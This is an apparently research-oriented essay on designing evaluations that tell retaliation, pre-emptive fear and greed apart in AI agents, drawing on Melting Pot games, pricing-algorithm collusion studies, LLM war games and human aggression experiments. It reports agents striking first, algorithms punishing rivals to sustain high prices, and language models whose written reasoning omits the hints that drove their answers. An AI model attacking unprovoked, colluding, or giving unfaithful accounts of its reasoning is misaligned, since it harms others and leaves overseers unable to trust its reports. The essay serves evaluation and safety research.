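Even a bot built to be peaceful plays hawk a little, because players start each round with one token of each kind and the payoff depends on the proportions they hold. A dove bot that gathers only five dove tokens ends up with six dove tokens and one hawk token, so it plays hawk with a weight of one in seven. The evaluator therefore needs to set a threshold for how much hawk weight counts as an attack.

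A partner that retaliates is a poor control for the never-attack condition, because whether it stays peaceful depends on what the focal agent does. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested 2,048 trained pricing agents against a scripted partner that kept its price high until the agent undercut it, then punished the agent permanently. They started each test at the cooperative price so that the punishment would not already be under way. In 1,577 cases, or 77%, the agent triggered the punishment by undercutting its partner within the first few periods. In those cases, an evaluator who treated the whole run as behaviour towards a peaceful partner would mostly be measuring a price war that the agent had started. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used a partner that always charged the high price, which is a much better control.

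In the eight-player matrix games, a bot that turns hostile after one defection may be reacting to a player other than the focal agent. It then defects against everyone it meets, including a focal agent that has only cooperated.

The partner that cooperates and then switches to defection can't replace a co-player that attacks once, because if the focal agent defects ten times after the switch, it may be retaliating for ten separate defections, like the retaliator in the earlier table, or still retaliating for the first.

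Ready-made scripts do not reliably provide a bot that attacks only once either. The Axelrod library describes its Sneaky Tit for Tat as a strategy that "tries defecting once", but the code defects in every round from the third onwards until the opponent defects. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It defects only once if the focal agent never defects, but if the focal agent answers each defection with another, the two take turns and Suspicious Tit for Tat defects five times in ten rounds.

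### The missing bots

The missing bots are simple to specify in a matrix game. All three cooperate until a chosen round. The first then keeps cooperating, the second defects only in that round, and the third defects from that round on. None of them responds to the focal agent's actions. Melting Pot's switching partner already behaves like the third bot, and the other two could use the same network with a different script.

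For Territory, the evaluator could start with a policy like the tolerant neighbour's, which moves around and claims a moderate number of walls, and block any shots it chooses to fire. This gives the never-attack co-player. Adding one forced shot gives the single-attack co-player. Adding a forced shot whenever the focal agent is in range, with a minimum gap between shots, gives the persistent attacker. If the policy rarely comes near the focal agent, a Puppet-style script can send it over at intervals in all three conditions.

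Because the evaluator blocks the co-player's other shots, the co-player never fires back, and a first strike by the focal agent does not change the condition. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a focal agent may discover during an episode that the co-player cannot defend itself, and behave worse than it would with one that could. The persistent attacker will also be less skilled than Melting Pot's aggressor, which is still worth using as a separate, harder test.

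Under Territory's removal rule, the persistent attacker's second hit would end the test. It could aim later shots at the focal agent's painted walls instead, since destroying them is also a provocation. Alternatively, the evaluator could choose a game in which removal is temporary. In the first version of Melting Pot, a hit in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, removes a player for only 50 steps. Changing Territory's rule would be worse, because the focal agent would then be playing a game it had not trained for.

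### Freezing the policy and clearing its memory

The focal agent's policy should be frozen in every condition. Otherwise the test may teach it to retaliate, and later episodes will measure a different agent from earlier ones. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their pricing algorithms, the algorithms averaged 0.669 with their training partners but 0.134 with partners they had not trained with, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, rematched algorithms that could still learn partly recovered their high prices after tens of thousands of further periods. A test with learning switched on would therefore have mixed the effects of the original training with those of learning during the test.

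A frozen policy can still adapt by using its memory. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents trained against varied co-players that infer what kind of opponent they face and adjust to it within an episode, without changing their weights. Such an agent could begin peacefully and start attacking once it learns that its neighbour does not fire back.

The evaluator should therefore clear the agent's memory between episodes. For a small network, this means resetting its internal state, and for a language-model agent, it means removing past conversations and stored notes. If memory carries over, an attack in episode 3 may lead the agent to fire on a peaceful co-player in episode 4, which the log will record as a first strike. If the deployed agent will keep its memories, it makes sense to run a second series of tests with memory left on and the conditions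 in random order.

### Random assignment and timing

Random assignment prevents other differences from correlating with the conditions. The evaluator should draw the condition, the co-player's colour and both starting positions at random for each episode, or run every starting state under all three conditions. Training several base policies for the co-player and using each one in every condition also helps keep the result from depending on the quirks of one bot.

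Results are easiest to interpret with one focal agent per episode. Melting Pot often tests several together, and they may act as a group. Trivedi and colleagues show two focal agents in the contest killing the only background player and then sharing the territory. It would be hard to say what either agent would have done alone.

The timing of attacks should be random as well. If every attack comes at step 300, and most walls have owners by then, a rise in fighting over the remaining walls will look like retaliation. But a forced shot needs a target, so the evaluator cannot fix the exact step in advance. The evaluator can instead draw a random step between, say, 200 and 600 in a 1,000-step episode, then wait until the focal agent is in range and can see the co-player. At that moment the co-player fires in the attack conditions and holds its fire in the peaceful one, and the evaluator compares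 what happens next.

Some focal agents will keep their distance, so their episodes will never reach the moment when the co-players' behaviour diverges. The evaluator can leave those episodes out of this comparison without favouring any condition, because the co-players behave identically until that moment. Leaving them out of the attack conditions only would be a mistake, because the remaining attack episodes would come from focal agents that had stayed close to their neighbours, while the peaceful episodes would still include agents that kept away. The evaluator should also report how often the moment never came.

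### Checking that the attack landed and was visible

In experimental psychology, a "manipulation check" tests whether a treatment happened and whether the participant noticed it. Here the evaluator needs to confirm that the shot hit the focal agent and that the agent could see who fired it.

Melting Pot records an event when one player zaps another and can include their identities, which makes it easy to check who attacked whom. The log should show no hits by the peaceful co-player, one by the single-attack co-player, and several by the persistent attacker. It should also show whether anyone else hit the focal agent.

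The focal agent may not see who attacked it. In most Melting Pot games, a player sees an area 11 squares wide and 11 deep, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind. A shot from two squares behind can therefore freeze or remove the focal agent without the attacker appearing in its view. The evaluator should check the focal agent's actual input at the time of the hit and just before it. In the matrix games, players cannot see each other's tokens, so the focal agent can detect a defection only by watching what its partner collects or from its own reward.

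With a language-model agent, the evaluator can also copy the agent after the episode and ask the copy who attacked it. Asking during the episode could change what the agent does next.

Researchers can use the same logs to check whether the co-players match. Before the chosen moment, the co-players should travel the same distance, claim the same number of walls and spend the same amount of time near the focal agent in every condition. If the seeds are matched, any difference at this stage comes from a fault in the set-up. Otherwise, a large difference is a reason to look for a fault.

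Some shots will miss. Dropping those episodes can bias the result, because an agent that dodges well would have more of its episodes dropped than one that stands still. The evaluator should report results for every episode in which the co-player fired, and separately for those in which the shot landed in plain view.

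## When the co-player never attacks: measuring first strikes and ruling out pre-emption

If the co-player never attacks, every attack the focal agent makes on it is a first strike, and the evaluator can count these directly from the log. Finding out why the agent attacked is harder. It may have attacked to get the co-player's apples, or to pre-empt an attack it wrongly expected.

### How often, how soon and how much harm

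The most useful single number is the share of episodes with at least one first strike. An average number of attacks can hide the difference between a rare outburst and a steady habit. An agent that attacks 50 times in one episode out of 100 has the same average as an agent that attacks once in each of 50 episodes, but the shares are 1% and 50%. The share rises with the length of the episode and the time the two agents spend near each other, so it is a fair comparison only between agents that had similar opportunities. (A share of zero does not prove that an agent never strikes first, and how much it does show depends on the number of episodes.)

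The time to the first strike should be measured from the moment the co-player is in range and in view, not from the start of the episode. An agent that fires within a few steps of that moment has had no chance to learn about this co-player, so the attack probably comes from its training or its instructions. An agent that waits 400 steps may have learned that the co-player doesn't fire back, or it may have run short of apples. The evaluator can test which explanation fits by starting some episodes with apples already scarce. Leaving out episodes without a first strike would make an agent that rarely attacks look quick to attack. The evaluator can include them by plotting the share of episodes still peaceful at each step.

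The harm done before the co-player first replies shows how serious the first strikes are. A co-player that never attacks never replies, so all the harm the focal agent does to it counts. With a co-player that defends itself, the evaluator should stop counting at the first reply, because later harm may be retaliation. Counting only hits can understate the damage. In Territory, an agent scores two hits whether it removes its neighbour at step 50 or step 900, but the earlier removal leaves the neighbour less time to earn reward. The evaluator can also rerun each episode with the same seed and the focal agent's shots blocked, and see how much more reward the co-player earns.

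### Why a first strike on a peaceful neighbour may be fear

The focal agent doesn't know that the co-player is peaceful. In one Territory test in Melting Pot's first version, a lone focal agent joins eight aggressive bots, and Leibo and colleagues write that it must always be on guard because a neighbour may attack at any time and permanently destroy its resources. An agent trained among such neighbours could learn to shoot before they do, and may also shoot first at a peaceful stranger.

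Game theory offers a way to separate this motive from greed. A prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier Gathering example, gives an agent both reasons to attack, but *Fairness over Equality* (2026) names two games that give only one, greed in Chicken and fear in Stag Hunt. In Chicken, an agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival but does worse by fighting back against an attacker than by giving way, so fear gives it no reason to attack.

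With the Stag Hunt payoffs that Leibo and colleagues print, two peaceful agents get 4 each, a lone attacker gets 3 and its victim 0, and two attackers get 1 each. Attacking a peaceful neighbour therefore costs the attacker a point. If q is the chance that the neighbour attacks, an agent that cares only about its own payoff does better by attacking when

3(1 − q) + 1q > 4(1 − q) + 0q,

which holds when q is above one half. An agent that attacks in this game either expects an attack more often than not or has some reason that the payoffs leave out.

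### Varying the threat and the gain separately

An evaluator can test for fear by independently varying whether the co-player can attack and whether the focal agent ends up better off harming a peaceful co-player than leaving it alone. The co-player stays peaceful in all four conditions, and the table shows which motives could explain a first strike in each.

| | Harming the co-player pays | Harming the co-player doesn't pay |
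|---|---|---|
| Co-player can attack | Greed, fear or both | Fear |
| Co-player cannot attack | Greed | Spite, a habit from training, or careless aim |

Suppose an agent strikes first in 40% of episodes when the co-player is armed and the agent gains from harming it. If the rate falls to 2% when the co-player is unarmed, but stays near 40% when harming an armed co-player brings no gain, the strikes are pre-emptive. A developer could try to reduce them by giving the agent better evidence that its neighbours are safe. If the rate instead stays at 40% against an unarmed co-player but falls sharply when there is nothing to gain, that suggests greed, and such evidence would not help. An agent might also attack only when it has both reasons, in which case removing either one brings the rate close to zero. If the rate is still 40% with no threat and no gain, neither motive explains it. The agent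 may be spiteful, but the evaluator should first check whether it aims at the co-player and whether it fires just as often when alone.

The focal agent must be able to tell which condition it is in. If the evaluator deletes the co-player's beam, the co-player looks the same as before and a frozen policy will treat it as armed. If the agent is a small network, armed and unarmed co-players need to look different, for example in colour, and the agent needs to have trained with both. Similarly, giving each agent apples that the other cannot pick removes the gain from driving a rival away, but an agent trained only with shared apples may keep attacking out of habit.

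With a language-model agent, the evaluator can state both facts in the prompt, but small changes of wording can have large effects. Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, which changed neither the threat nor the gain. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. (All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials per condition.) The four prompts should therefore match in length and tone, and each fact should appear in several wordings.

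Disarming a co-player also stops it from hitting back. A greedy agent that fears reprisals may leave an armed neighbour alone but rob an unarmed one, so disarming the co-player could increase the agent's first strikes. This increase could cancel out a drop in pre-emptive strikes. A third kind of co-player, able to fire only after being hit, would separate the two effects because it can retaliate but poses no threat to an agent that leaves it alone.

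Some experiments change the threat an agent faces and its gain from attacking at the same time. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes a simulated ocean in which a full-strength attack kills outright. With the damage halved, agents attacked much less and spent more time looking for food. But every agent's attack became weaker, so each had less to gain by attacking and less to fear from its neighbours.

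Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, varied the perceived threat directly. They divided a simulated town of 25 language-model agents into two groups and continually inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some statements asserted or denied that the other group posed a material threat, meaning a threat to the agents' safety and resources. Others asserted or denied that it threatened their values and traditions. The material threat raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as the threat to values did, as measured by the coefficients in a statistical model. This is good evidence that a belief alone can make such agents hostile, but weaker evidence of pre-emption, because the material threat combined physical danger with competition for resources and the agents could have been responding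 to either.

### Paid aggression in the laboratory

Psychologists have long had a version of this problem. In the Taylor Aggression Paradigm, a volunteer plays reaction-time games against a fictitious opponent and chooses before each round how severely to punish the opponent for losing. Since the opponent also appears to choose punishments, the volunteer's choices are mostly replies. Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021), in *Proactive vs. Reactive Aggression*, built separate versions of the task for unprovoked and provoked aggression and analysed the behaviour of 69 participants in both.

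Participants could blur the opponent's screen during the game, on a scale from 1 (no blur) to 4, instead of punishing the opponent afterwards. The proactive and reactive versions had 40 trials each. In the proactive version, only the participant could blur the other's screen, and participants knew this. In the reactive version, the opponent also blurred the participant's screen, more heavily as the task went on. The average blur level participants chose was 2.26 in the proactive version and 2.39 in the reactive one. Within the reactive version, the average rose from 2.10 after a round without provocation to 2.71 after the strongest provocation.

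The proactive task removes provocation and the threat of interference, but participants still had a strong financial reason to interfere. Their chance of winning a round was 30% at level 1 (no interference) and 90% at level 4 (the maximum). The researchers paid two euros for each win among five randomly chosen rounds, so someone who never interfered could expect about three euros and someone who always chose the maximum about nine. The task therefore measures paid aggression, in the bottom left of the table above, and cannot show whether anyone would have blurred the screen with nothing to gain.

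People who interfered more in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.718. One likely reason is that interference helped them win in both. A high score in the reactive version is therefore poor evidence that someone is especially prone to retaliate, unless their score in the proactive version is much lower. Everyone played the proactive version first, so habits carried over into the reactive one may also have raised the correlation. Only about half the participants believed the opponent was real, and those who did interfered more in the proactive version. Clearing a trained agent's memory between versions prevents it from carrying habits over, though it too may recognise that it is being tested.

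Despite the correlation, the two kinds of aggression may have partly separate mechanisms. Gramegna, Barbieri and Bolognini (2025), in *Dissociating prefrontal contribution to reactive and proactive aggression*, gave both tasks to 30 adults while applying a weak current to the front of the brain. In the 15 women, one arrangement of the electrodes increased proactive aggression and the opposite arrangement reduced reactive aggression. The evidence is limited because the groups were small.

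### Pre-emptive strike games

Some experiments remove the profit from attacking but keep the fear of being attacked. *The Preemptive Strike Game* (Simunovic) describes a game meant to capture attacks that people make only because they feel a need to defend themselves. As *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) explains, two strangers each receive money and sit in front of a button for up to a minute. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays a small cost, inflicts a much larger loss on the other, and disables the other's button. Nobody gains money by pressing, so the only financial reason to press is to stop the other person from doing so first.

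In the original experiment, which Mifune and colleagues summarise, each player started with 1,500 yen and could press a button that cost them 100 yen and took 1,000 from the other player. Almost half the participants pressed it when both players had working buttons, but only one of 26 did when the other player's button didn't work. The comparison also tests for spite, because a successful attack left the attacker with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500 in both versions. Someone who enjoyed being ahead could therefore have attacked without being threatened, but hardly anyone did. Fear of retaliation doesn't complicate the result, because the first press disabled the other player's button.

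Pressing can be a sensible response to even a small risk of attack. In the original game, if two players who both press are equally likely to win, pressing has the lower expected cost once the chance of an attack exceeds about 18%. Almost half the players attacked, so their fear was well founded, even though nobody could gain by starting a fight. Mifune and colleagues then ran the game with 176 students and cut the victim's loss to 500 yen, which raises the threshold to a third, and only 19.3% pressed. An evaluator could use the same calculation to test an agent, by raising the stated risk of attack in steps and noting the level at which the agent begins to strike.

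A later experiment found more attacks on unarmed partners. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022) reports that 56.5% of participants paid to attack when both players had a button, and 32.4% did so when the partner had none and could not hurt them. The instructions may partly explain the attacks on unarmed partners, because they described pressing the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. If participants in the one-sided game read the same description, some may have thought they were defending themselves.

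Liu and colleagues then added a blue button, which cost each player 10 coins and prevented any further attack without inflicting the larger loss. When both players were armed, 46.4% chose the blue button and only 13.0% the harmful red one. When the partner was unarmed, 11.3% chose blue and 16.9% red. Most people who felt threatened evidently wanted safety more than harm. Red was about as common with a threat as without one, so fear probably doesn't explain those choices. A similar button would be a good addition to tests of artificial agents. An agent that attacks out of fear should switch to it, provided the agent understands what it does, while a spiteful agent has no reason to.

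Participants in *War or Peace?* also rated themselves unlikely to attack someone who could not attack them, though the question was hypothetical. A result from Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) fits the fear account less well. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, they found that the attack rate was highest when a group of three faced one person. They had expected it to be highest among people facing a group of three, since groups inspire more fear than individuals.

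### Language models in a game that ends at the first attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, put language models in a game where retaliation is impossible. In each period, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, and all choices take effect together. The game ends after any period with an attack, so no agent ever has an earlier attack to answer. Each agent played against copies of the same model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and each played 20 games in each of four treatments, or 80 games per treatment. (Simulated crises in which the other side can answer are better suited to studying deterrence.)

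In the baseline, two agents played for an unknown number of periods without communicating. In the other treatments, a third agent joined, the agents were told that the game had exactly ten periods, or they could send public messages. The last column of the table shows the share of agents that attacked, calculated from Chupilkin's counts of one-sided and simultaneous wars.

| Treatment | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 | Agents that attacked |
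|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 51 of 52 | 79 of 160 (49%) |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Known end | 100% | 60 of 80 | 132 of 160 (83%) |
| Messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 41 of 160 (26%) |

The share of games with a war overstates how often a single agent strikes first, because it takes only one attacker to start a war. It also rises with the number of agents even if each agent is no more likely to attack, though here the individual rate rose too. The pooled baseline figure hides large differences between models. Chupilkin's results imply war rates of 95% for GPT-5, 90% for Gemini, 75% for GPT-5 Mini and zero for Sonnet. Almost every baseline war began in the first period, when the agents had no history, so these attacks must have resulted from the prompt and the models' training.

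This does not show whether they attacked from greed or fear. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes in the prompt without giving numbers. Attacking alone was best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. A prisoner's dilemma has the same order, so both greed and fear give an agent reason to attack in every treatment.

The differences between treatments don't settle the question either. A third agent adds a possible attacker, which fits fear, but it also makes peace less likely to last, so a greedy agent gives up less by ending it. A known end removes the value of future peace for fearful and greedy agents alike. When agents could send messages, simultaneous wars fell from 27 to 7 while one-sided wars went from 25 to 27. Fewer attackers will coincide less often whatever their motive, so this pattern doesn't show that reassurance removed the fearful attacks and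 left the greedy ones. If each of two agents attacked independently at the 26% rate in the table, 80 games would produce on average about 5 simultaneous and 30 one-sided wars, close to the actual counts. Agents also saw each other's messages only from the period after they were sent. Since nearly all the wars began in period 1, the fall in their number must have come from knowing that messages were possible, or from the change in the prompt, and not from anything the other agent wrote.

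Two changes to the prompt would add the missing conditions. Ranking mutual peace above attacking alone turns the game into a Stag Hunt and removes greed as a reason to attack. Telling the agent that the other player can only do nothing removes fear as a reason. The evaluator should also replace the second copy of the model with a scripted player that never attacks. In Chupilkin's games, one agent's attack ended the game, so no one could see whether the other would have attacked later.

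### What an agent's stated reasons add

Chupilkin also asked each agent for a private explanation of every choice. GPT-5 wrote in one baseline game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which sounds like fear. In a game with three agents, it gave two motives: attacking would bring its best outcome if the others were peaceful and avoid its worst if they were not. Sonnet explained its restraint as a way to test whether cooperation could work. These explanations show which considerations a model can put into words and suggest what to test next.

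The agents' explanations are less useful for counting motives. Chupilkin sorted them by recurring phrases and classed 27.9% of those in the baseline as precautionary or pre-emptive and 50.8% as cooperation under an unknown horizon. But a peaceful game produced 20 explanations, two for each of ten periods, while a war in the first period produced two. The baseline yielded 666 explanations and 79 attacks. About 186 explanations were precautionary or pre-emptive, so at least 107 of them accompanied decisions not to attack. The scheme also had no category for greed, although Chupilkin notes that attackers sometimes wrote about exploiting the other side.

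The order of the answer also matters. The prompt asked for the action first, then a message, then the reasoning. A model that answers in that order chooses its action before writing any reasoning, unless it reasoned earlier in text that the log does not contain. Asking for the reasoning first would be better, but would not guarantee that it was complete. Chupilkin warns against treating the logs as a direct view of what the models were thinking.

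A model's stated reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments that planted a hint such as "the answer is C" in a question. Models usually chose the hinted answer and wrote a justification that almost never mentioned the hint, even though they would often have answered differently without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning models explain their answers more faithfully than other models, but also that a model can seem faithful while omitting a key factor. These experiments mostly use quiz questions with planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead changes details of more varied prompts to see which details alter a model's behaviour, and finds cases where the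 written reasoning omits important parts of the decision.

The same method works for attacks. If an agent writes that it struck because it feared an attack, the evaluator can disarm the co-player and run the decision again. If the agent still strikes, and now gives a different reason, fear was not necessary for the attack. One of Masumori and Ikegami's agents blamed an unanswered message. In a case like that, the evaluator could supply a friendly reply and see whether the agent still attacks.

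Evaluators often use a second language model to read thousands of explanations and label the motives, which can introduce bias. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how people and models judge the motives of a whistleblower. When people explained in their own words why an employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version of the story, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Only 0% to 1% of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B did. When the whistleblower reported, Gemma and four Claude models also gave lower ratings than people did for self-interest and intent to harm.

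Wu and Shi then compared Gemma's ratings with readings of its internal activity. The two did not clearly differ for intent to harm and self-interest, so the ratings did not seem to omit suspicion that was present in the internal readings. The ratings were higher than the internal readings for duty and concern for others. Telling the model to be more candid might therefore reduce some of its overstatement of good motives without making it better at detecting malice. The internal readings come from one fairly small model, and a whistleblower is a more sympathetic figure than an agent that shoots its neighbour, so the size of the bias may differ for such an agent.

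When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma named a harmful motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. A model that labels attacks may likewise recognise spite when the attacker writes about a grudge but miss it when the attacker doesn't, for example when an agent describes every attack as self-defence. Models can still be useful for sorting motives that a text states openly. Wu and Shi used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to code the human answers, and its coding correlated at 0.91 with that of the original researchers.

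An evaluator can check a labelling model on attacks where the experiment has narrowed down the motive. If an agent attacks an unarmed co-player for profit and the model labels the attack as self-defence, the label is wrong, unless the agent misunderstood the rules. The error rate on such cases shows how far to trust the model's labels when the co-player is armed and either motive is possible.

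## When the co-player attacks once: measuring the response to a single provocation

When an otherwise peaceful co-player attacks once, the focal agent has been provoked but faces no continuing threat. Any harm it does later may be retaliation or harm it would have done anyway. To find out which, the evaluator compares the agent's behavior after the attack with its behavior after an equally noticeable but harmless act.

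### Forcing the attack

The evaluator freezes the focal agent's policy and lets it play with the peaceful co-player until its attack rate levels off. Otherwise, a change already under way would look like a response to the attack. Frick let pricing algorithms run for 50 periods with learning switched off before forcing a price cut, so that prices had time to settle. In a game like Gathering, play never settles completely because apples grow and agents wander, so the evaluator only needs the attack rate, averaged over many seeds, to stop rising or falling.

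At a random step, the co-player hits the focal agent once. It then returns to peaceful play and stays peaceful whatever the focal agent does, so there is only one attack to retaliate for. The evaluator records the harm the focal agent does to every other agent for a short period before the attack and a longer one after it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, for example, recorded prices for 5 periods before a forced change and 40 after. If many agents are still attacking when the recording stops, the recording should run longer.

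### Delay, size, duration, aim and return to peace

Suppose the co-player hits the focal agent at step 312. The focal agent hits the co-player at steps 318, 321 and 340, hits a bystander at step 322, and then goes back to picking apples. The delay is 6 steps. The size of the response is three hits on the co-player, and its duration is 22 steps, from the first hit to the last. The focal agent's aim is 75%, because three of its four hits landed on the co-player.

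A co-player that has just attacked is usually the nearest target, so the share of the agent's hits that land on it should be compared with the share after the co-player does something harmless. If the share is 75% in both cases, the agent may just be hitting whoever is close. Hits on bystanders also matter, because an agent that responds to every attack by shooting a third party endangers neighbours who have done nothing, even if it never starts a fight.

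The agent has returned to peace when its attack rate returns to its level before the attack and stays there. The test should allow small deviations from that level. In about half of Frick's runs, a forced price cut set off a small oscillation that died away gradually, and requiring the exact earlier price would have dated the return too late. An agent that never returns within the recording, like the grudge-holder in the earlier table, should count as not having returned, because dropping it from the average would make the group look more forgiving than it is.

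A single log cannot show which of the three hits were responses to the attack. Plotting the average harm per step after a real attack and after a harmless act is a better way to measure delay and duration. The delay runs from the attack until the two curves separate, and the duration lasts from then until they meet again. But den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), discussing experiments with pricing algorithms in *Artificial Collusion*, point out that an average can look like punishment even when a large minority of runs contain none. They recommend defining the pattern first and then counting the runs that fit it.

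### The retaliation effect

The harmless act is called a sham provocation. The retaliation effect is the harm the focal agent does to the co-player after a real attack minus the harm it does after a sham:

retaliation effect = E[H | do(attack), s] − E[H | do(sham), s]

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for R(s), and both versions start from the same saved state. The difference between the sham and no event is also worth reporting, because it shows how strongly the agent reacts to any disturbance. In the hypothetical results below, H is the number of hits on the co-player in the next 50 steps.

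| Focal agent | After an attack | After a sham | No event | Retaliation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Easily startled agent | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Indiscriminate attacker | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Predator on the defenceless | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −3.0 |

The easily startled agent makes 2.8 more hits after an attack than when nothing happens, but it does nearly as much harm after the sham, which is a harmless act. The hits that follow the sham are first strikes. Without the sham, this agent would look like the strongest retaliator of the four.

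Common measures of retaliation leave out this comparison. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) follows earlier work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and counts any defection in the round after an opponent's defection as retaliation. A player that always defects therefore gets the highest possible retaliation score, even though it would defect whatever its opponent did.

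*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) comes closer. It describes a training method that compares how an agent acts just after a rival defects with how it acts just after the rival cooperates, and reduces the agent's reward in proportion to the difference. The difference is zero for a player that always defects, because it acts the same way in both cases. But the difference is measured as a distance between two probability distributions, which has no sign, so an agent that becomes gentler after a defection gets the same penalty as one that becomes more aggressive by the same amount.

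### What the controls rule out

A sham provocation controls for the possibility that the agent reacts to any surprise, and it is the hardest control to design. A shot that passes just beside the focal agent looks and sounds like an attack, but if misses tended to come before hits in training, the agent may fire to prevent the next hit. It is safer to use both a near miss and an equally conspicuous act with no hostile meaning, such as the co-player suddenly painting a wall. For a language-model agent, if the provocation is a message saying that a neighbour burned down the agent's fence, the sham can be a message of the same length saying that the neighbour repainted it.

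Even a good sham leaves out the loss that an attack usually causes, and a robbed agent may attack simply because it is short of food. To test for this, the evaluator can remove the same amount of food without another agent taking it, for example through a sudden blight. If the agent then attacks its neighbours as often as it does after a theft, it is reacting to the loss.

In the **no-event** control, the co-player carries on as before. This shows how much harm the agent would have done anyway, for example because apples were running out.

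**Random policy.** An agent that acts at random, such as the same network with untrained weights, replaces the focal agent. This shows what the rules of the game produce by themselves. In Melting Pot's berry-growing game, a hit freezes its victim, so even a random agent would do less harm just after an attack than just after a sham. An evaluator who didn't know this might conclude that a trained agent had backed down.

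Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. To test for this, the evaluator can make the focal agent's training partner and a stranger, such as an agent trained the same way in a separate run, each carry out the same attack. If the focal agent responds only to its partner, the response is a habit of the pair and is weak evidence of how the agent would treat others.

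### How pricing algorithms respond to a forced price cut

Economists have tested this method more thoroughly than anyone else, because they use it to decide whether pricing algorithms collude. When two firms charge high prices, each could gain for a while by undercutting the other. Prices may stay high because each firm's algorithm punishes undercutting, or because neither algorithm has learned that undercutting would be profitable.

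Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of pricing algorithms with Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the two prices charged in the last period, and updates one entry after every period. The pairs settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, to the level that maximized its profit in that period, and afterwards let both algorithms follow their tables again.

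After one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own price in the next period. In most cases prices were back to normal after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the algorithm that made it in more than 95% of cases, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish.

They also considered a simpler explanation, that prices return to their resting point after a push as a pendulum does. But they found that after a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices below the forced price in the next period, and a pendulum doesn't swing further out before it comes back. However, this argument assumes a smooth path, which a Q-learning table need not produce. As Frick notes, Q-learning treats prices as an unordered set, so the entry for one price gives no information about the entry for the next price up.

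### The same response to a price rise

A forced price rise makes a good sham attack because it is as noticeable as a price cut but sends customers to the other firm instead of harming it. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports that price rises also set off price wars. It adds that algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and punish departures from those too.

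In the 1,024 frozen pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, the rival lowered its price almost as often after a forced rise as after a forced cut, and by a similar amount. After an undercut, the rival's price fell by an average of 0.303 from 1.775. After a rise to the monopoly price, it fell by roughly 0.27, from about 1.78 to about 1.51. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves a retaliation effect of about 0.03, a tenth of the apparent punishment. The forced changes were also similar in size, as the paper's demand formula gives an average undercut of about 0.17 and a rise of about 0.15.

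Training produced the price drop, though what triggers it is disputed. A price picked at random from the 15 available would be below the starting level about 60% of the time, and the rival's price fell far more often than that.

Other algorithms behave differently. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) used neural networks instead of tables, and the rival lowered its price within five steps of a forced cut in only 2 of 50 runs. The language-model agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) lowered their prices on average after a rival's cut and raised them after a rise, and the response faded over several periods. They would pass the sham test that the Q-learners fail, but simply copying the rival's price would produce the same result. Cutting well below the rival's new price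 would be better evidence of punishment.

### Punishing any departure from the agreed price

The main defence of the original interpretation is that a punishment rule doesn't have to distinguish between price cuts and rises. Under a trigger rule, an agent keeps to the agreed price and punishes any departure from it, whether a cut or a rise. Epivent and Lambin call this behaviour "admissible in equilibrium", but note that it fits poorly with how people collude. Frick writes that an algorithm should punish an upward deviation, however advantageous, because it disrupts the equilibrium.

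Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a trigger rule could respond to a price rise, so they looked for other signs of such a rule. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 combinations of last period's prices led to the same resting point, either a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. These algorithms return to their old prices after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, taking about 14 steps, while trained pairs did so in 99.2% of trials, taking about 5. A return to the old price is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has punished its rival and then forgiven it.

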